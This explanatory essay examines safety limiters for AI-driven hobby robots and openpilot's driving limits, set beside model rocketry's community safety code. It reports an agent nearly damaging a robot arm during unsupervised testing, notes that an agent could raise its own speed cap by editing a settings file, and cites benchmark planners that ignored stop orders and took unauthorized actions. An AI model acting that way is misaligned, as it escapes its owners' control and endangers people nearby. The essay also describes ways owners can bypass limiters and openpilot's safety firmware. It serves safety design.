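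When Bercik ran out of Codex credits, he handed the project to Claude Fable 5.1. Careful calibration had not worked, so he told Claude to find the table by lowering the gripper until it met resistance. Claude kept testing while he was out. After he got back, the gripper pressed down almost hard enough to pull the arm out of its clamps. It stopped before anything broke, and Claude corrected the software without being asked.

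That night, Bercik put out three blocks for the arm to move, promised that the workspace would stay clear, told Claude not to keep asking whether it was, and went to bed. In the morning all three blocks were in the marked area.

A $415 arm can't do much damage, but the same habits would be much riskier with a stronger one. In *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk*, Plappert (2026) put together an industrial-grade arm with cameras and remote controls for under €5,000, about a tenth of what a comparable set-up cost in 2020. It is hard to guarantee a clear workspace overnight in a house with children, and the agent that drove Bercik's arm could also rewrite the code that protected the arm.

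### What a skill contains

OpenClaw users can attach a machine by installing a skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts for one kind of task. They have connected OpenClaw to desktop robots, as in *ClawBody*, and to a grid of 900 motorized pins at the MIT Media Lab.

SunFounder's *Using OpenClaw to Control PiCrawler* describes a skill for a small robot spider. The skill's folder holds an installer, scripts, reference material and a file called SKILL.md, which contains safety rules, code templates and a list that matches requests such as "stand up" to Python code. The model reads SKILL.md and decides what to run.

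A new OpenClaw installation may only be able to chat, so SunFounder has the owner give it full permission to run commands on the Raspberry Pi. The safety rules include having the robot stand before walking and sit afterwards. A supplied script could enforce these rules for commands that go through it, but the model runs other code for dancing and push-ups, where a rule holds only if the model follows it. Models often do, but the small open models in the drone study described earlier were bad even at following a required command format.

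Two guides on the Open Robotics forum show how to connect OpenClaw to the same seven-jointed arm, the AgileX Nero, but they give the model very different amounts of freedom.

In *Controlling the Nero Robotic Arm with OpenClaw*, the model writes a new Python program for each request. The skill instructs the model to remind the owner to clear the area and to start with small, slow movements, but the template the model copies from sets the speed at 80% of the maximum, and another line suggests 100%. The template also waits up to three seconds for a movement to finish, then continues even if it hasn't. The arm's electronics may impose limits, but the guide adds none.

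*AgileX NERO Robotic Arm Control with OpenClaw* describes a setup in which the model chooses one of three actions: wave, shake hands or return to a resting position. A fixed script then moves the arm using joint angles from a settings file. As long as the model uses that script, misunderstanding a request could make the arm shake hands at the wrong time, but it couldn't make the arm swing arbitrarily.

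This is a much better design, though it handles stopping badly. Only a written instruction requires the model to end one gesture before starting the next. When someone interrupts a gesture, the script moves the arm back to its centre position, still at 80% speed, but a person whose sleeve is caught would want the arm to stay still.

### The model asks and another program decides

A limiter is a separate program or circuit that checks each command and blocks any that exceed fixed limits, regardless of the model's output. Openpilot, the driving software covered in the next section, has one between its main program and the car. ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework similar to OpenClaw, includes one in its robot kit.

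ZeroClaw's *Robot Kit Overview* describes a small wheeled robot made from about $350 to $550 of parts. Its models run on the Raspberry Pi itself, so no provider oversees it. The overview sums up the design as "The AI can REQUEST movement, but SafetyMonitor ALLOWS it." With the default settings published by ZeroClaw, a movement goes through these steps:

1. The model requests a direction, a distance and, if it wishes, a speed.
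2. The monitor checks the sensors and refuses to move if anything is within 0.3 metres. The model receives an error message.
3. If the path is clear, the robot may travel at up to 0.5 metres per second. Within 0.9 metres of an obstacle, the monitor cuts this to 30%, or 0.15 metres per second.
4. If the robot hits something and triggers a bump switch, it stops and reverses 15 centimetres.
5. If the sensors send no data for five seconds, the monitor blocks all movement.
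6. If no new command arrives for 30 seconds, a timer called a watchdog stops the motors. This covers a model that has frozen or lost its connection.
7. A person can press an emergency stop button at any point.

The obstacle checks provide most of the protection against collisions, because a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second can travel 15 metres before a 30-second watchdog stops it. That is longer than most living rooms. A five-second limit would still allow single moves of 2.5 metres.

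The button may do nothing if the Raspberry Pi has crashed, which is one of the most likely reasons to press it. According to the overview, the button cuts all motors, but the wiring diagram in ZeroClaw's *Robot Kit Setup* connects it to an input pin on the Raspberry Pi. Pressing it changes the voltage on that pin, and software then has to detect the change and stop the motors.

A button that cuts power to the motors, directly or through a relay, works whatever the software is doing. In *Finally, a report on Sigyn's safety system*, a discussion among hobby robot builders, one builder reported using such relays in earlier versions of a robot. Another participant warned that ordinary brushed motors can run out of control if the program controlling them fails. Cutting the power suits a wheeled robot, but an arm without brakes will drop whatever it is holding and may itself fall on someone.

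### Five rules for a children's robot

The robot kit also comes with a personality file, ZeroClaw's *Buddy the Robot*, which tells the model to be a playful companion for children. It lists five safety rules under the words "NEVER BREAK THESE". The limiter fully backs only one of them:

- Never approach a child faster than walking speed. The speed cap enforces this, since 0.5 metres per second is well below an adult's walking pace.
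- Keep one metre away unless invited closer. The monitor enforces only 0.3 metres, and its distance sensors can't tell a child from a sofa.
- Never go near stairs or pools. The parts list has no sensor that looks down for an edge.
- Stop immediately if asked. The model has to be listening, and the kit's speech tool takes between one and ten seconds to turn sound into text.
- Alert an adult if a child seems hurt or upset. This depends entirely on the model.

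The text rules are still useful, because a model that follows them will avoid some accidents the sensors would miss. But a parent who reads the file could easily mistake all five for guarantees. A cheap downward-facing sensor connected to the monitor would do more to prevent falls down stairs than any written rule.

### Leaving the limiter out by accident

The monitor checks driving commands only if the owner's program sends them through a component called SafeDrive. ZeroClaw's *Robot Kit API* warns owners to always use SafeDrive on a working robot, because the plain drive tool bypasses the safety checks.

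The kit's ZeroClaw source code has one function that loads the robot's tools with the guard and another that loads them without it. The sample program in the kit's introduction, which ZeroClaw (2026) published in February, uses the unguarded function. So does the quick-start sample for gloamy, a second project with the same design. A beginner who copies either sample into a real robot will be running it without the guard, but will have good reason to think the guard is there. The developers could fix this in minutes by making the guarded version the default and giving the other an alarming name.

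ZeroClaw also publishes one-line commands for owners whose robot won't move. One, marked "testing only!", halves the minimum obstacle distance to 15 centimetres, and another, marked "dangerous!", turns off collision prediction. Owners who have spent an evening troubleshooting will probably try them and may forget to change the settings back.

### An arm told to move too fast

An arm needs different limits from a wheeled robot. A joint limit restricts how far each joint can turn, a workspace limit keeps the gripper inside a chosen area, and a speed limit applies to both.

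VideoSDK makes software for operating a robot arm remotely, and sets the arm's limits on the computer beside it. VideoSDK warns in its documentation that a limit "configured anywhere else is a suggestion". The arm moves only while the operator holds down a control called a deadman switch. If the operator lets go or the network falters, the arm holds its position. The system is for human operators, but its checks would work just as well on commands from a model.

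RCAN's *Safety Conformance*, part of an open specification for robots, directly applies the same principle to AI. The model must not be able to change the safety limits, disable proximity monitoring or alter the state of the emergency stop.

An example shows the difference from the code-writing Nero skill. Suppose a model sends an arm a command to swing its gripper 0.6 metres across a table in half a second, an average of 1.2 metres per second. The owner wants to cap the speed at 0.25 metres per second, the figure that the international standard for industrial robots uses for manual operation at reduced speed. The figures below are illustrative and ignore the time the arm takes to speed up and slow down.

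| Layer | Commands pass straight through | Limiter beside the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Requests 1.2 m/s, despite written advice to go slowly | Makes the same request |
| Agent framework | Runs the program | Runs the program |
| Limiter | None | Refuses the move, or slows it to 0.25 m/s so that it takes 2.4 seconds |
| Controller and motors | Move at 1.2 m/s if the hardware can | Move at 0.25 m/s at most |
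| Watchdog, if fitted | Does nothing, because a command has just arrived | Does nothing, for the same reason |
| Person who takes half a second to press stop | Presses as the arm completes its swing | Presses after the gripper has moved 12.5 cm |

The stop button is useful only because the speed cap gives the person time to react. The cap also cuts the arm's kinetic energy to about one twenty-third of its uncapped value.

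### What a limiter misses

Bercik's gripper pushed too hard, but a speed and position limiter would have allowed the movement because the gripper was over its own table and not moving too fast. An arm that touches things therefore also needs a limit on force, which the controller can estimate from the current the arm's motors draw.

A permitted movement can also come at the wrong moment. A gripper will close as gently on a finger as on a block, and a limiter that checks only joint angles will allow both. ZeroClaw has an option to require approval before each movement, but it is off by default. Bercik had a similar check and waived it so that he could sleep. Anyone who wants a robot to work alone will do the same, so the check is most likely to be missing when nobody is there to see what happens.

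A watchdog checks only that commands keep arriving. The Nero waving script sends a new one every few seconds until someone interrupts it, so a 30-second watchdog would never stop it. A steady stream of commands also doesn't mean that the robot is moving as commanded. *Detecting execution collapse before hard E-stop* describes a free tool that compares the commands with the robot's measured motion, which can reveal that its wheels are slipping.

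Both the owner and the agent may be able to remove a limiter. ZeroClaw keeps its limits in an ordinary text file, so an agent that can edit files on that computer could raise its own speed cap because a user asked it to hurry. ZeroClaw's *Hardware subsystem* restricts the framework's hardware tools to devices the owner has listed. That can keep an agent away from an unlisted heater, but it doesn't control how the agent uses a listed motor. Putting the limits on a separate small controller that the agent can't reprogram prevents the agent from changing them, though the owner can still unplug the controller.

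When a limit fails, the owner needs to know what happened. Bercik regretted leaving himself no proper way to review his robot arm's overnight work, and had to look for screenshots Claude had taken. RCAN requires a tamper-evident log of every emergency stop and limit violation. Without such logs, other builders learn of near misses like Bercik's only if someone writes a blog post, so these accounts are a poor basis for estimating how often home robots cause harm.

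### Testing whether a robot will stop

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, tested whether robot agents stay within their permissions and under human control, as well as whether they finish their tasks. The benchmark defines seven measures, including unauthorized actions, recovery from failure, response to human override and the completeness of records. The experiment covered five of them, with 125 scenarios in simulated homes and four systems:

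- a planner that cared only about finishing the task;
- the same planner with a filter that checks permissions, watches for changed conditions and keeps a log;
- a planner that scores each action by how feasible it looks;
- a planner that writes code, which makes it the closest of the four to the first Nero skill.

In the 25 override scenarios, a simulated supervisor told the robot to stop or changed its instructions partway through a task. The task-only and feasibility planners never detected the override. The code-writing planner detected it in 56% of cases and complied in 40%, while the filtered planner did both every time.

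In the scenarios that tested for unauthorized actions, the filter also reduced them from 34% of the original planner's actions to zero, but task completion across the whole experiment fell from about 90% to 70%. Part of that drop reflects correct behavior, since a robot that obeys an order to stop will often leave its task unfinished.

Two of the planners scored zero on override because they had no mechanism for detecting one, which makes these results less surprising than they look. The researchers also wrote both the filter and the rules for judging it, used simplified imitations of two published systems, and relied on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The experiment supports building in a way to interrupt the robot, but it can't show how quickly a real arm would stop.

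The recovery results are even less informative. All four systems scored between 0.997 and 1.0, although none completed more than 48% of the tasks in those scenarios. Qin and colleagues conclude that the test was too easy, because a robot that blindly retried after a failure rarely broke a rule.

A hobbyist can test a real emergency stop at home. ZeroClaw's checklist calls for a first run with simulated motors, then one with the robot on blocks and its wheels off the ground. It also calls for at least three metres of clear space around the robot and an emergency stop that responds in under a second. At the kit's default top speed, the robot could travel up to half a metre in that time, so the checklist sets a lower speed of 0.3 metres per second for the first run.

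## openpilot, the driving system owners install themselves

Openpilot is driving software from comma.ai, a small company in San Diego. It steers, accelerates and brakes an ordinary car, including at motorway speed, while the driver supervises. A limiter sits between its AI model and the car. Thousands of people use openpilot on public roads, so it is a close parallel to a hobby agent that could kill someone.

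### A letter, 15 questions and a free download

George Hotz, known for hacking the iPhone, announced the comma one in September 2016. The $999 kit would give certain Honda and Acura cars better lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car in front. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had sent Hotz a cease-and-desist letter that January. According to Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016), he replied that the state's requirements did not apply because a driver had to monitor the system constantly.

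On 20 October, comma.ai published two safety guarantees. The driver could retake control by pressing either pedal or the cancel button, and the software would stay within the limits of Honda's own system. A week later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, wrote to Hotz. *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit* (Crowe, 2016) quotes the letter. NHTSA thought it was not enough to say that drivers remained responsible, because some would probably use the kit "in a manner that exceeds its intended purpose".

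The letter came with 15 questions, which Tatarevic goes through one by one in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*. NHTSA asked which roads and speeds the kit was safe for, what testing supported those answers, and what would happen if someone plugged it into an unsupported car. Two questions were about the rear-view mirror, which the kit replaced. Hotz had until 10 November to answer or risk a fine of $21,000 a day.

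Tatarevic thought Hotz could have answered NHTSA's questions in a day, and pointed out that the agency had urged a delay but had not ordered him to cancel. A day seems optimistic for the questions about testing. On a drive with two reporters that September, the prototype had lost its connection to the car's sensors, and Hotz had to pull off the road and restart the car.

Hotz cancelled the product on 28 October, tweeting that he would much rather spend his life "building amazing tech" than deal with regulators and lawyers. On 30 November, comma.ai released the software for free, along with plans for a home-built device called the Neo. Korosec (2016) reports in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild* that the company had redesigned parts of the Neo to make it easier for hobbyists to build. Within half a day, people were trying to adapt the code to a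 Tesla and a Ford.

Hotz believed he had found a gap in the law. "NHTSA only regulates physical products that are sold," he said, according to Nextgov's *To Dodge Regulators, Self-Driving Car Startup Released All Its Code for Free* (2016). NHTSA had no comment. Its letter had kept an unproven kit off the market, but a month later hobbyists could get a similar system and install it in whatever car they liked. VentureBeat reported that the Neo would drive for up to six minutes before telling the driver to take the wheel. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers almost 11 kilometres in that time.

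The company has since gone back to selling hardware. Its current device, the comma four, launched in 2025 at $999 and now costs $799. The company's February 2026 list, *openpilot supports 325+ vehicles*, is already out of date, as comma.ai now advertises more than 350. The company also sells an add-on that connects a desktop graphics card, mounted in the passenger footwell or under a seat, to run a driving model with a billion parameters, 30 times as many as the standard model.

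Volunteers maintain several forks. Sunnypilot, one of the best known, has a setting that keeps steering assistance on while the driver brakes, whereas standard openpilot switches off.

### How the limits work

A neural network on the windscreen device computes the path the car should take. Its commands pass through the panda, a separate microcontroller with its own safety firmware, before they reach the car.

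The panda enforces the driver's right to take over. According to an older comma.ai post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the firmware keeps a variable called "controls_allowed", which becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels or brakes. While it is false, the panda blocks openpilot's driving commands. The 2016 guarantee covered both pedals, but the current one, on the company's *Safety* page, covers only the brake pedal and the cancel button. The older post notes that GM and Tesla also let drivers press the accelerator without disengaging.

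The panda also caps how hard openpilot can steer, accelerate and brake. An early description of the design gives limits of 2 m/s² for acceleration and 3.5 m/s² for braking. Carmakers usually set a torque limit in the car's own steering system as well.

A camera facing the driver provides the remaining protection. Software on the windscreen device watches for signs of distraction and sounds an alert.

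The steering cap follows international standards for driver assistance. Suppose the neural network fails and demands full steering towards the next lane. Under the published limit, the car needs at least 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. If the sideways acceleration *a* is constant, the distance moved is:

d = ½at²

Moving one metre in 0.9 seconds therefore requires an acceleration of 2 × 1 ÷ 0.9², or about 2.5 m/s², a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. The table shows how far a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) would move before the driver's correction took effect.

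| Delay before the correction | Distance sideways | Distance forwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.3 m | 15 m |
| 0.9 seconds | 1.0 m | 27 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 2.8 m | 45 m |

A typical American motorway lane is 3.7 metres wide, which leaves a car 1.8 metres wide about 0.95 metres on each side, so the car takes roughly 0.9 seconds to reach the next lane. A driver with both hands on the wheel may well correct the steering sooner than that, but one who is reading a message could easily take 1.5 seconds, and by then the whole car is in the next lane. The steering cap therefore gives very little protection unless the driver is paying attention.

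### Can owners safely change the neural network?

In the same older post, comma.ai claims that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network", or on anything else running on the windscreen device. The panda checks every command against the same limits, however the network produced it. The company therefore tells people they can change the models, the controls and even the sensors, as long as they leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone.

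This separation lets comma.ai release a far larger driving model without redesigning the limits. It also suits experiments like the Corolla test described earlier, in which a general-purpose model sent its commands through openpilot.

The claim is true only in a narrow sense. In the car industry, "functional safety" means protection against malfunctioning electronics, such as a fault that jerks the steering wheel, and the panda does limit that. But the post also lists an attentive driver as one of its three safety principles, and the software that checks attention runs on the windscreen device, using a different neural network from the one that drives. An owner who replaces everything on that device could remove the driver monitoring without touching the panda.

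The other weakness is the company's assumption that "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a car that a driver supervises. The driver may also do nothing. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, examines two crashes from early 2024. In both, a Ford using the carmaker's hands-free system hit a stationary car at over 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before impact. The crashes killed three people.

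An actuator cap would not have helped in either crash, because it can only block a command, and there was no command to block. When the driver is looking elsewhere, avoiding a stationary car depends largely on the network detecting it in time. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. So the car's safety depends on how good the network is, even if every limit in the panda works.

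The caps can also lengthen emergency stops. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs about 129 metres to stop at 3.5 m/s², compared with about 56 metres under emergency braking at 8 m/s². The lower limit protects the car behind when the system brakes for a false alarm, but the driver has to brake harder in a real emergency.

Driver monitoring did not prevent the Ford crashes. In San Antonio, the stopped car was in plain view for about 12 seconds. The Ford warned its driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact that he was looking away, but a brief glance at the road was enough to reset the timer. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably using her phone, and the system could not distinguish looking at a phone held in front of her from looking at the road behind it.

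These crashes involved Ford's system, so they do not show how often openpilot would fail. Openpilot's driver monitoring may be better than Ford's. Consumer Reports ranked an earlier comma device above the carmakers' systems it tested in 2020, partly because the device kept drivers engaged. But the United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, so no official test would show whether a fork had weakened openpilot's. NTSB has called the need for such a standard urgent.

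### Rules for forks

Openpilot's MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code, so comma.ai can't use copyright to stop a dangerous fork. It relies on its trademark and its servers instead. The *Safety* page sets these rules:

- A fork must not disable or weaken driver monitoring.
- It must not disable or weaken the checks on excessive steering, acceleration or braking.
- If it changes any of the safety code, it must keep the full set of safety tests, add tests for its own changes, and pass them all.
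- A fork that changes the safety code also cannot use the openpilot trademark, even if it passes every test.

Failure to comply "will get you and your users banned from comma.ai servers".

The testing rule is the most useful of these. It lets developers of a fork such as sunnypilot try a different way of disengaging while keeping the tests for everything else. Anyone can rerun the automated tests on a public fork to check that a steering cap still works, but the tests can't show that a new feature is wise, because the fork's developers decide what the extra tests check.

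Banning users as well as authors gives owners a reason to avoid a reckless fork. It also gives its authors a reason to fix it, since most people who maintain a popular fork want users. But a ban doesn't stop a car from running the fork, because the servers mainly store and display recorded drives, and comma.ai advertises that the comma four needs no app, subscription or account.

An owner who doesn't care about the servers can easily evade the rules. According to *openpilot*, the project's main page on GitHub, the setup screen accepts a web address for custom software. The safety firmware has a mode that allows all output. comma.ai disables this mode in released versions, but an owner can compile and install a version that includes it. comma.ai also acknowledges in *openpilot Documentation* that openpilot can run on other hardware.

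The company can inspect a fork that someone publishes, but may never learn about one that an owner keeps private. The carmaker's limits inside the steering system would usually still apply to a private fork, and they take more effort to remove than anything in openpilot.

Devices upload driving data to comma.ai by default, according to the newer edition of *openpilot*, so banning a fork that has removed its safety checks also cuts off data that might show it crashing. The company could keep most of the penalty without losing that information if it still accepted crash data but refused to display drives or provide extra services.

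### What US law asks of the seller, the installer and the owner

No federal agency has to approve a driver-assistance system before it goes on sale. Carmakers and equipment makers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and require a recall if it finds a safety defect. The duties fall very unevenly on the people involved with openpilot:

| Person or company | Must recall unsafe equipment | Must not disable required safety equipment | Must report crashes |
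|---|---|---|---|
| comma.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author of a free fork | Unsettled | Unsettled | No, unless NHTSA names them |
| Garage paid to install the device | Generally no | Yes | No |
| Owner who installs it at home | No | No | No |

Hotz's 2016 argument no longer helps comma.ai much. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) treats driver-assistance systems as motor vehicle equipment and explicitly includes software. It also cites a 1975 court ruling that failures from foreseeable misuse can support finding a defect. Foreseeable misuse was the concern in the letter to Hotz, and a warning to pay attention does not resolve it.

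The company now also sells a device for running openpilot, with the most commonly installed software preinstalled. Its GitHub page says that openpilot is "not a product" and that users must indemnify the company. These terms may matter in a dispute with the owner, but they can't bind a pedestrian who never agreed to them, and they don't limit NHTSA's powers. IEEE Spectrum wrote in 2016 that a licence could shift responsibility for free code to the person who downloads it, but that Hotz could be liable if he sold a product containing that code.

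Fork authors who sell nothing have a stronger argument that they fall into the gap Hotz described. US courts have treated source code as a form of speech since the 1990s, but it can still be regulated. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it because of what the program did. Whether NHTSA could demand a recall of free driving software remains unsettled.

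The rule for installers comes from a federal ban on making "inoperative" any equipment that a federal safety standard requires. The ban covers manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses, so a garage can't knowingly disable a customer's airbags. It does not mention owners working on their own cars.

Fitting a comma device probably disables nothing that the standards require. Automatic emergency braking may become an exception, because on some cars an experimental setting that lets openpilot control the speed also turns off the carmaker's emergency braking. A recent federal standard will require that braking on new cars. Once it applies, a garage that knowingly turned on the setting for a customer could break the law, but an owner who did the same thing at home would not.

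Owners still have to obey state law, which generally holds the driver responsible, and they can be sued or prosecuted after a crash. Openpilot will not keep them within the speed limit. Its maker's FAQ, *What is openpilot?*, gives a hard maximum of about 92 mph, higher than any posted limit in the United States, and makes owners responsible for complying with local law.

### Crash reports and what they miss

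Federal crash reporting does cover add-on systems. NHTSA named comma.ai in its 2021 order and again in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which applies to equipment makers as well as carmakers. The company must report a crash on a public road if openpilot was in use at any point from 30 seconds before it until it ended, and if at least one of these things happened:

- someone died;
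- someone went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag went off.

It has five days to report after learning of the crash. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

If a fork runs on a comma device, comma probably still has to report a crash it hears about, because the car contains equipment comma made. The fork's author has no such duty. NHTSA confirmed in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that only the companies it has named must report, and that the order places no duty on individual consumers.

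A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford filed 35 crash reports between July 2021 and December 2025, and NTSB found that Ford learned of at least 16 of the crashes from the driver or the driver's representative. NHTSA's database lists automatic data from the car as the source for only two, and does not show how Ford learned of 11 others. NTSB concluded that NHTSA's crash data is "likely not comprehensive".

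Crashes involving an add-on may be harder still to identify. A police officer may not recognise the device on the windscreen of an ordinary Toyota. Openpilot uses the same kinds of steering and braking messages as the carmaker's own system, so the car's crash recorder may not distinguish between the two systems. An owner who has removed the driver monitoring also has a reason not to mention it.

Well-documented openpilot crashes are hard to find in public sources, but that is weak evidence of how safe the system is. By 2025, comma.ai counted more than 100 million miles driven with its devices, of which openpilot had driven 56%. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 56 million miles would produce 0.7 deaths on average, with about a 50% chance of none. If openpilot were twice as dangerous as ordinary driving, there would still be about a 26% chance of none.

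Showing with 95% confidence that openpilot's fatality rate was below the national average would take about 250 million miles without a death. The company's devices now record nearly a million minutes of driving a day. At an assumed average of 40 mph, and with 56% of the distance driven by openpilot, the system would drive 250 million miles in about two years. A fair comparison would take longer, because people use openpilot heavily on motorways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads.

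Mileage alone cannot show how safe openpilot is if crashes go unrecorded. NHTSA no longer requires companies to file a monthly report when they have no crashes to declare, so the absence of a report from comma.ai could mean that there were no crashes or that the company did not hear of any. The agency plans to turn its reporting order into a permanent regulation, and it could use that process to require add-on devices to record each crash, including which fork was running and whether driver monitoring was on. An owner could still erase the record or install other firmware, but investigators would no longer have to rely on the driver to tell them that openpilot was in the car.

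## How model rocketry wrote its own safety rules

Comma.ai's rules cover only forks, and it can enforce them only through its trademark and some servers. Model rocketry has had a community safety code since 1958, a set of rules that a hobby association writes for its members and enforces at its own events. Many states have since added closely related rules to their fire regulations, and landowners often require the associations' insurance before lending a field.

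### A motor from a factory

In the 1950s, a teenager who wanted to fly a rocket usually had to make the motor. A common recipe was zinc dust and sulphur, and some people packed match heads into a metal pipe. Young people often wrote for advice to G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer who had worked at the White Sands missile range in New Mexico. In *Be Smart! Be Safe!*, Stine (1958) told readers of a modelling magazine that some of them had already lost a hand.

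Orville Carlisle, a Nebraska shoe-shop owner with an interest in fireworks, developed a safer motor. His brother wanted a small rocket to show at lectures on the history of aviation. *Early Model Rocket Timeline* (Dean, 2005), a hobbyist's chronology, records that Carlisle mailed Stine a set of his rockets in early 1957 after reading one of Stine's articles. By October, when Sputnik launched, the two had formed a company and a fireworks manufacturer was making the motors. In November they founded an association, which became the National Association of Rocketry (NAR) a year later.

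The motor is a thick paper tube that holds a pressed charge of propellant and a clay nozzle. When the propellant runs out, a slow-burning delay lets the rocket coast upwards, and then a small charge pushes out the parachute. Because the rest of the rocket is paper, balsa and plastic, an exploding motor would produce "nothing but confetti", a NAR official told Time magazine. The flyer never handles loose chemicals and fires the motor electrically from a distance.

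The American Rocket Society, a professional body, was "flatly opposed" to amateur rocketry, according to Science and Mechanics' *How and Where to Fire Rockets Safely* (1958), although some of its members supervised students in their own time. A ban would have been hard to enforce against teenagers who could build rockets at home. Carlisle and Stine offered them a better alternative to pipes filled with match heads, and by the mid-1960s a motor cost as little as 25 cents.

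The first code had 15 points and allowed home-made motors if the builder did library research, worked under a knowledgeable adult and wore a shatterproof face shield. Stine gave a reason for every rule, because he thought it did no good to forbid something without explaining why. The code banned fuses, for example, because nobody can switch off a smouldering fuse.

The National Association of Rocketry's current *Model Rocket Safety Code* permits only certified motors, which are made commercially and have been tested and approved by a recognized hobby body. That rule also suited Stine and Carlisle's business interests, since they sold motors. Those interests are a reason to check carefully the numbers people used against home-mixed fuel, though they don't make the fuel any safer.

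### One in seven

Time's *Birds in the Hand*, a report from NAR's eighth national meet in the mid-1960s, cites NAR's estimate that eight years earlier, home-made rockets were killing or maiming one in seven of the young people and other laymen who tried to mix fuel and fire them.

Time gives no data for the estimate, which probably comes from a November 1958 study by the American Rocket Society. Dean traces that study to figures that the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) had published earlier that year. Two months after the study, the society passed a motion against "any amateur experimentation whatsoever with rocket propellants", so the estimate's likely source already wanted the activity stopped.

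The bigger problem is that nobody knew how many people were mixing fuel. If fire departments hear of 100 injured experimenters and 600 unhurt ones, the injury rate appears to be one in seven. But if another 9,300 people mixed fuel unnoticed, the true rate is one in a hundred. Officials hear about injured people far more often than about people whose rocket fizzled, so any rate estimated this way will be too high, and nobody can tell by how much. The estimate also counts a death the same as a burnt hand.

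Some rocketeers also objected that the figure smeared careful amateurs. Popular Mechanics' *These Rocketeers Play Safe* (1958) describes a public firing by the Reaction Research Society in California. A siren and a red flag gave warning, the crowd sheltered in trenches behind earth barricades a thousand feet away, and the crew fired the rocket from a blockhouse. In *NAR President Requests* (1999), an online argument that began with NAR's president, Mark Bundick, one participant reported that the society claimed never to have had an injury at its official events. Another blamed Stine's "propaganda" for the picture of amateurs as "basement bombers".

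Both claims can be roughly right, since the safety record of a club with a blockhouse is little evidence of the risk to a 14-year-old with a pipe. But the society's record shows that home-made motors need not maim one person in seven if people are shielded by enough concrete. NASA's *Model Rocket Safety* still warns that attempts to mix fuel kill and maim students every year, but it gives no figure.

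Nobody can calculate how many injuries the factory-made motor prevented, because there is no reliable injury rate for the 1950s. The case that it made the hobby safer is still convincing enough, because it moved the most dangerous step from the home to manufacturers who could repeat it thousands of times under test.

### Motors, flyers and fire codes

NAR and the Tripoli Rocketry Association, the other large American body, each have a safety code for flyers. Three standards from the NFPA, a private organisation that writes model fire codes for governments to adopt, underlie these codes. NFPA 1122 covers model rockets, NFPA 1127 covers larger high-power rockets, and NFPA 1125 covers the manufacture of motors, including a 200°C limit on the casing temperature of small motors.

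*Launch Fever* (Lubliner, 2024), a column by the chairman of NAR's safety committee, explains that NAR's codes are short versions of the NFPA ones, simple enough for children to use. NAR, Tripoli and the motor makers all sit on the NFPA committee, along with enforcement officials, testing laboratories and insurers. Hobbyists have long had this sort of access. When the New Jersey Bureau of Engineering and Safety drew up its rocket regulation, its advisory committee included Stine, a hobby-shop owner, two local rocket societies and the safety chief of an army arsenal.

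A club can discipline only its members, but once a state adopts a fire code, it applies to everyone in the state and a fire marshal can enforce it. NAR says most states have adopted NFPA 1122. Lubliner says more cautiously that "many states" have adopted the standards, though not always all three.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has its own rocket classes because rockets share the sky with aircraft. These classes depend partly on total impulse, which is a motor's average thrust multiplied by its burn time. A motor that averages 500 newtons of thrust for four seconds has a total impulse of 2,000 newton-seconds (N·s). A letter indicates each motor's impulse range, and the maximum doubles with each successive letter, so the largest M motor has four times the impulse of the largest K.

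| | Model rocket | High-power rocket | Advanced high-power rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA class | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Main limits | 125 g of propellant, 1.5 kg in total, no substantial metal parts | 40,960 N·s | 889,600 N·s |
| FAA permission | None | Waiver for a place and time | Waiver, with more technical detail |
| Who may fly | Anyone, including children | Certified adults, and juniors under supervision | Certified adults, after a Tripoli committee reviews the flight |

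A club has to apply for a Class 2 waiver more than 45 days before a launch, describing the rockets, altitudes and recovery systems and including a map. Before the launch, it tells air traffic control, which warns pilots. The waiver lets rockets share the airspace, but aircraft keep priority. Some waivers allow very high flights. *Yeah, so rockets* (Wasson, 2026) describes an annual event in a Kansas field where the local club regularly has permission to fly to 50,000 feet.

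High-power flyers can earn three levels of certification. For each level, they must fly and recover a suitable rocket in front of an experienced member. Level 1 allows H and I motors. Level 2 adds a written test and allows motors up to L. Level 3 requires experienced members to review the design before the flight and allows motors of M and above. Sellers of large motors generally ask for proof of certification. Federal explosives regulation also applied to some of these motors, which led to the lawsuit described in the next section.

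NAR tests each type of motor before it goes on sale, retests it from time to time, and runs a system for reporting malfunctions, according to NAR's *Rocket Safety*. An association can withdraw approval from a bad motor, and nobody may then fly it at a Tripoli launch. No hobby agent has anything like this. Buyers of certified motors can rely on test firings by someone independent of the seller, while the owner of a home robot has only the developer's word that the limiter works.

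### A launch under the Tripoli code

The Tripoli Rocketry Association's (2024) safety code, updated that October, requires several checks of a rocket before anyone can launch it.

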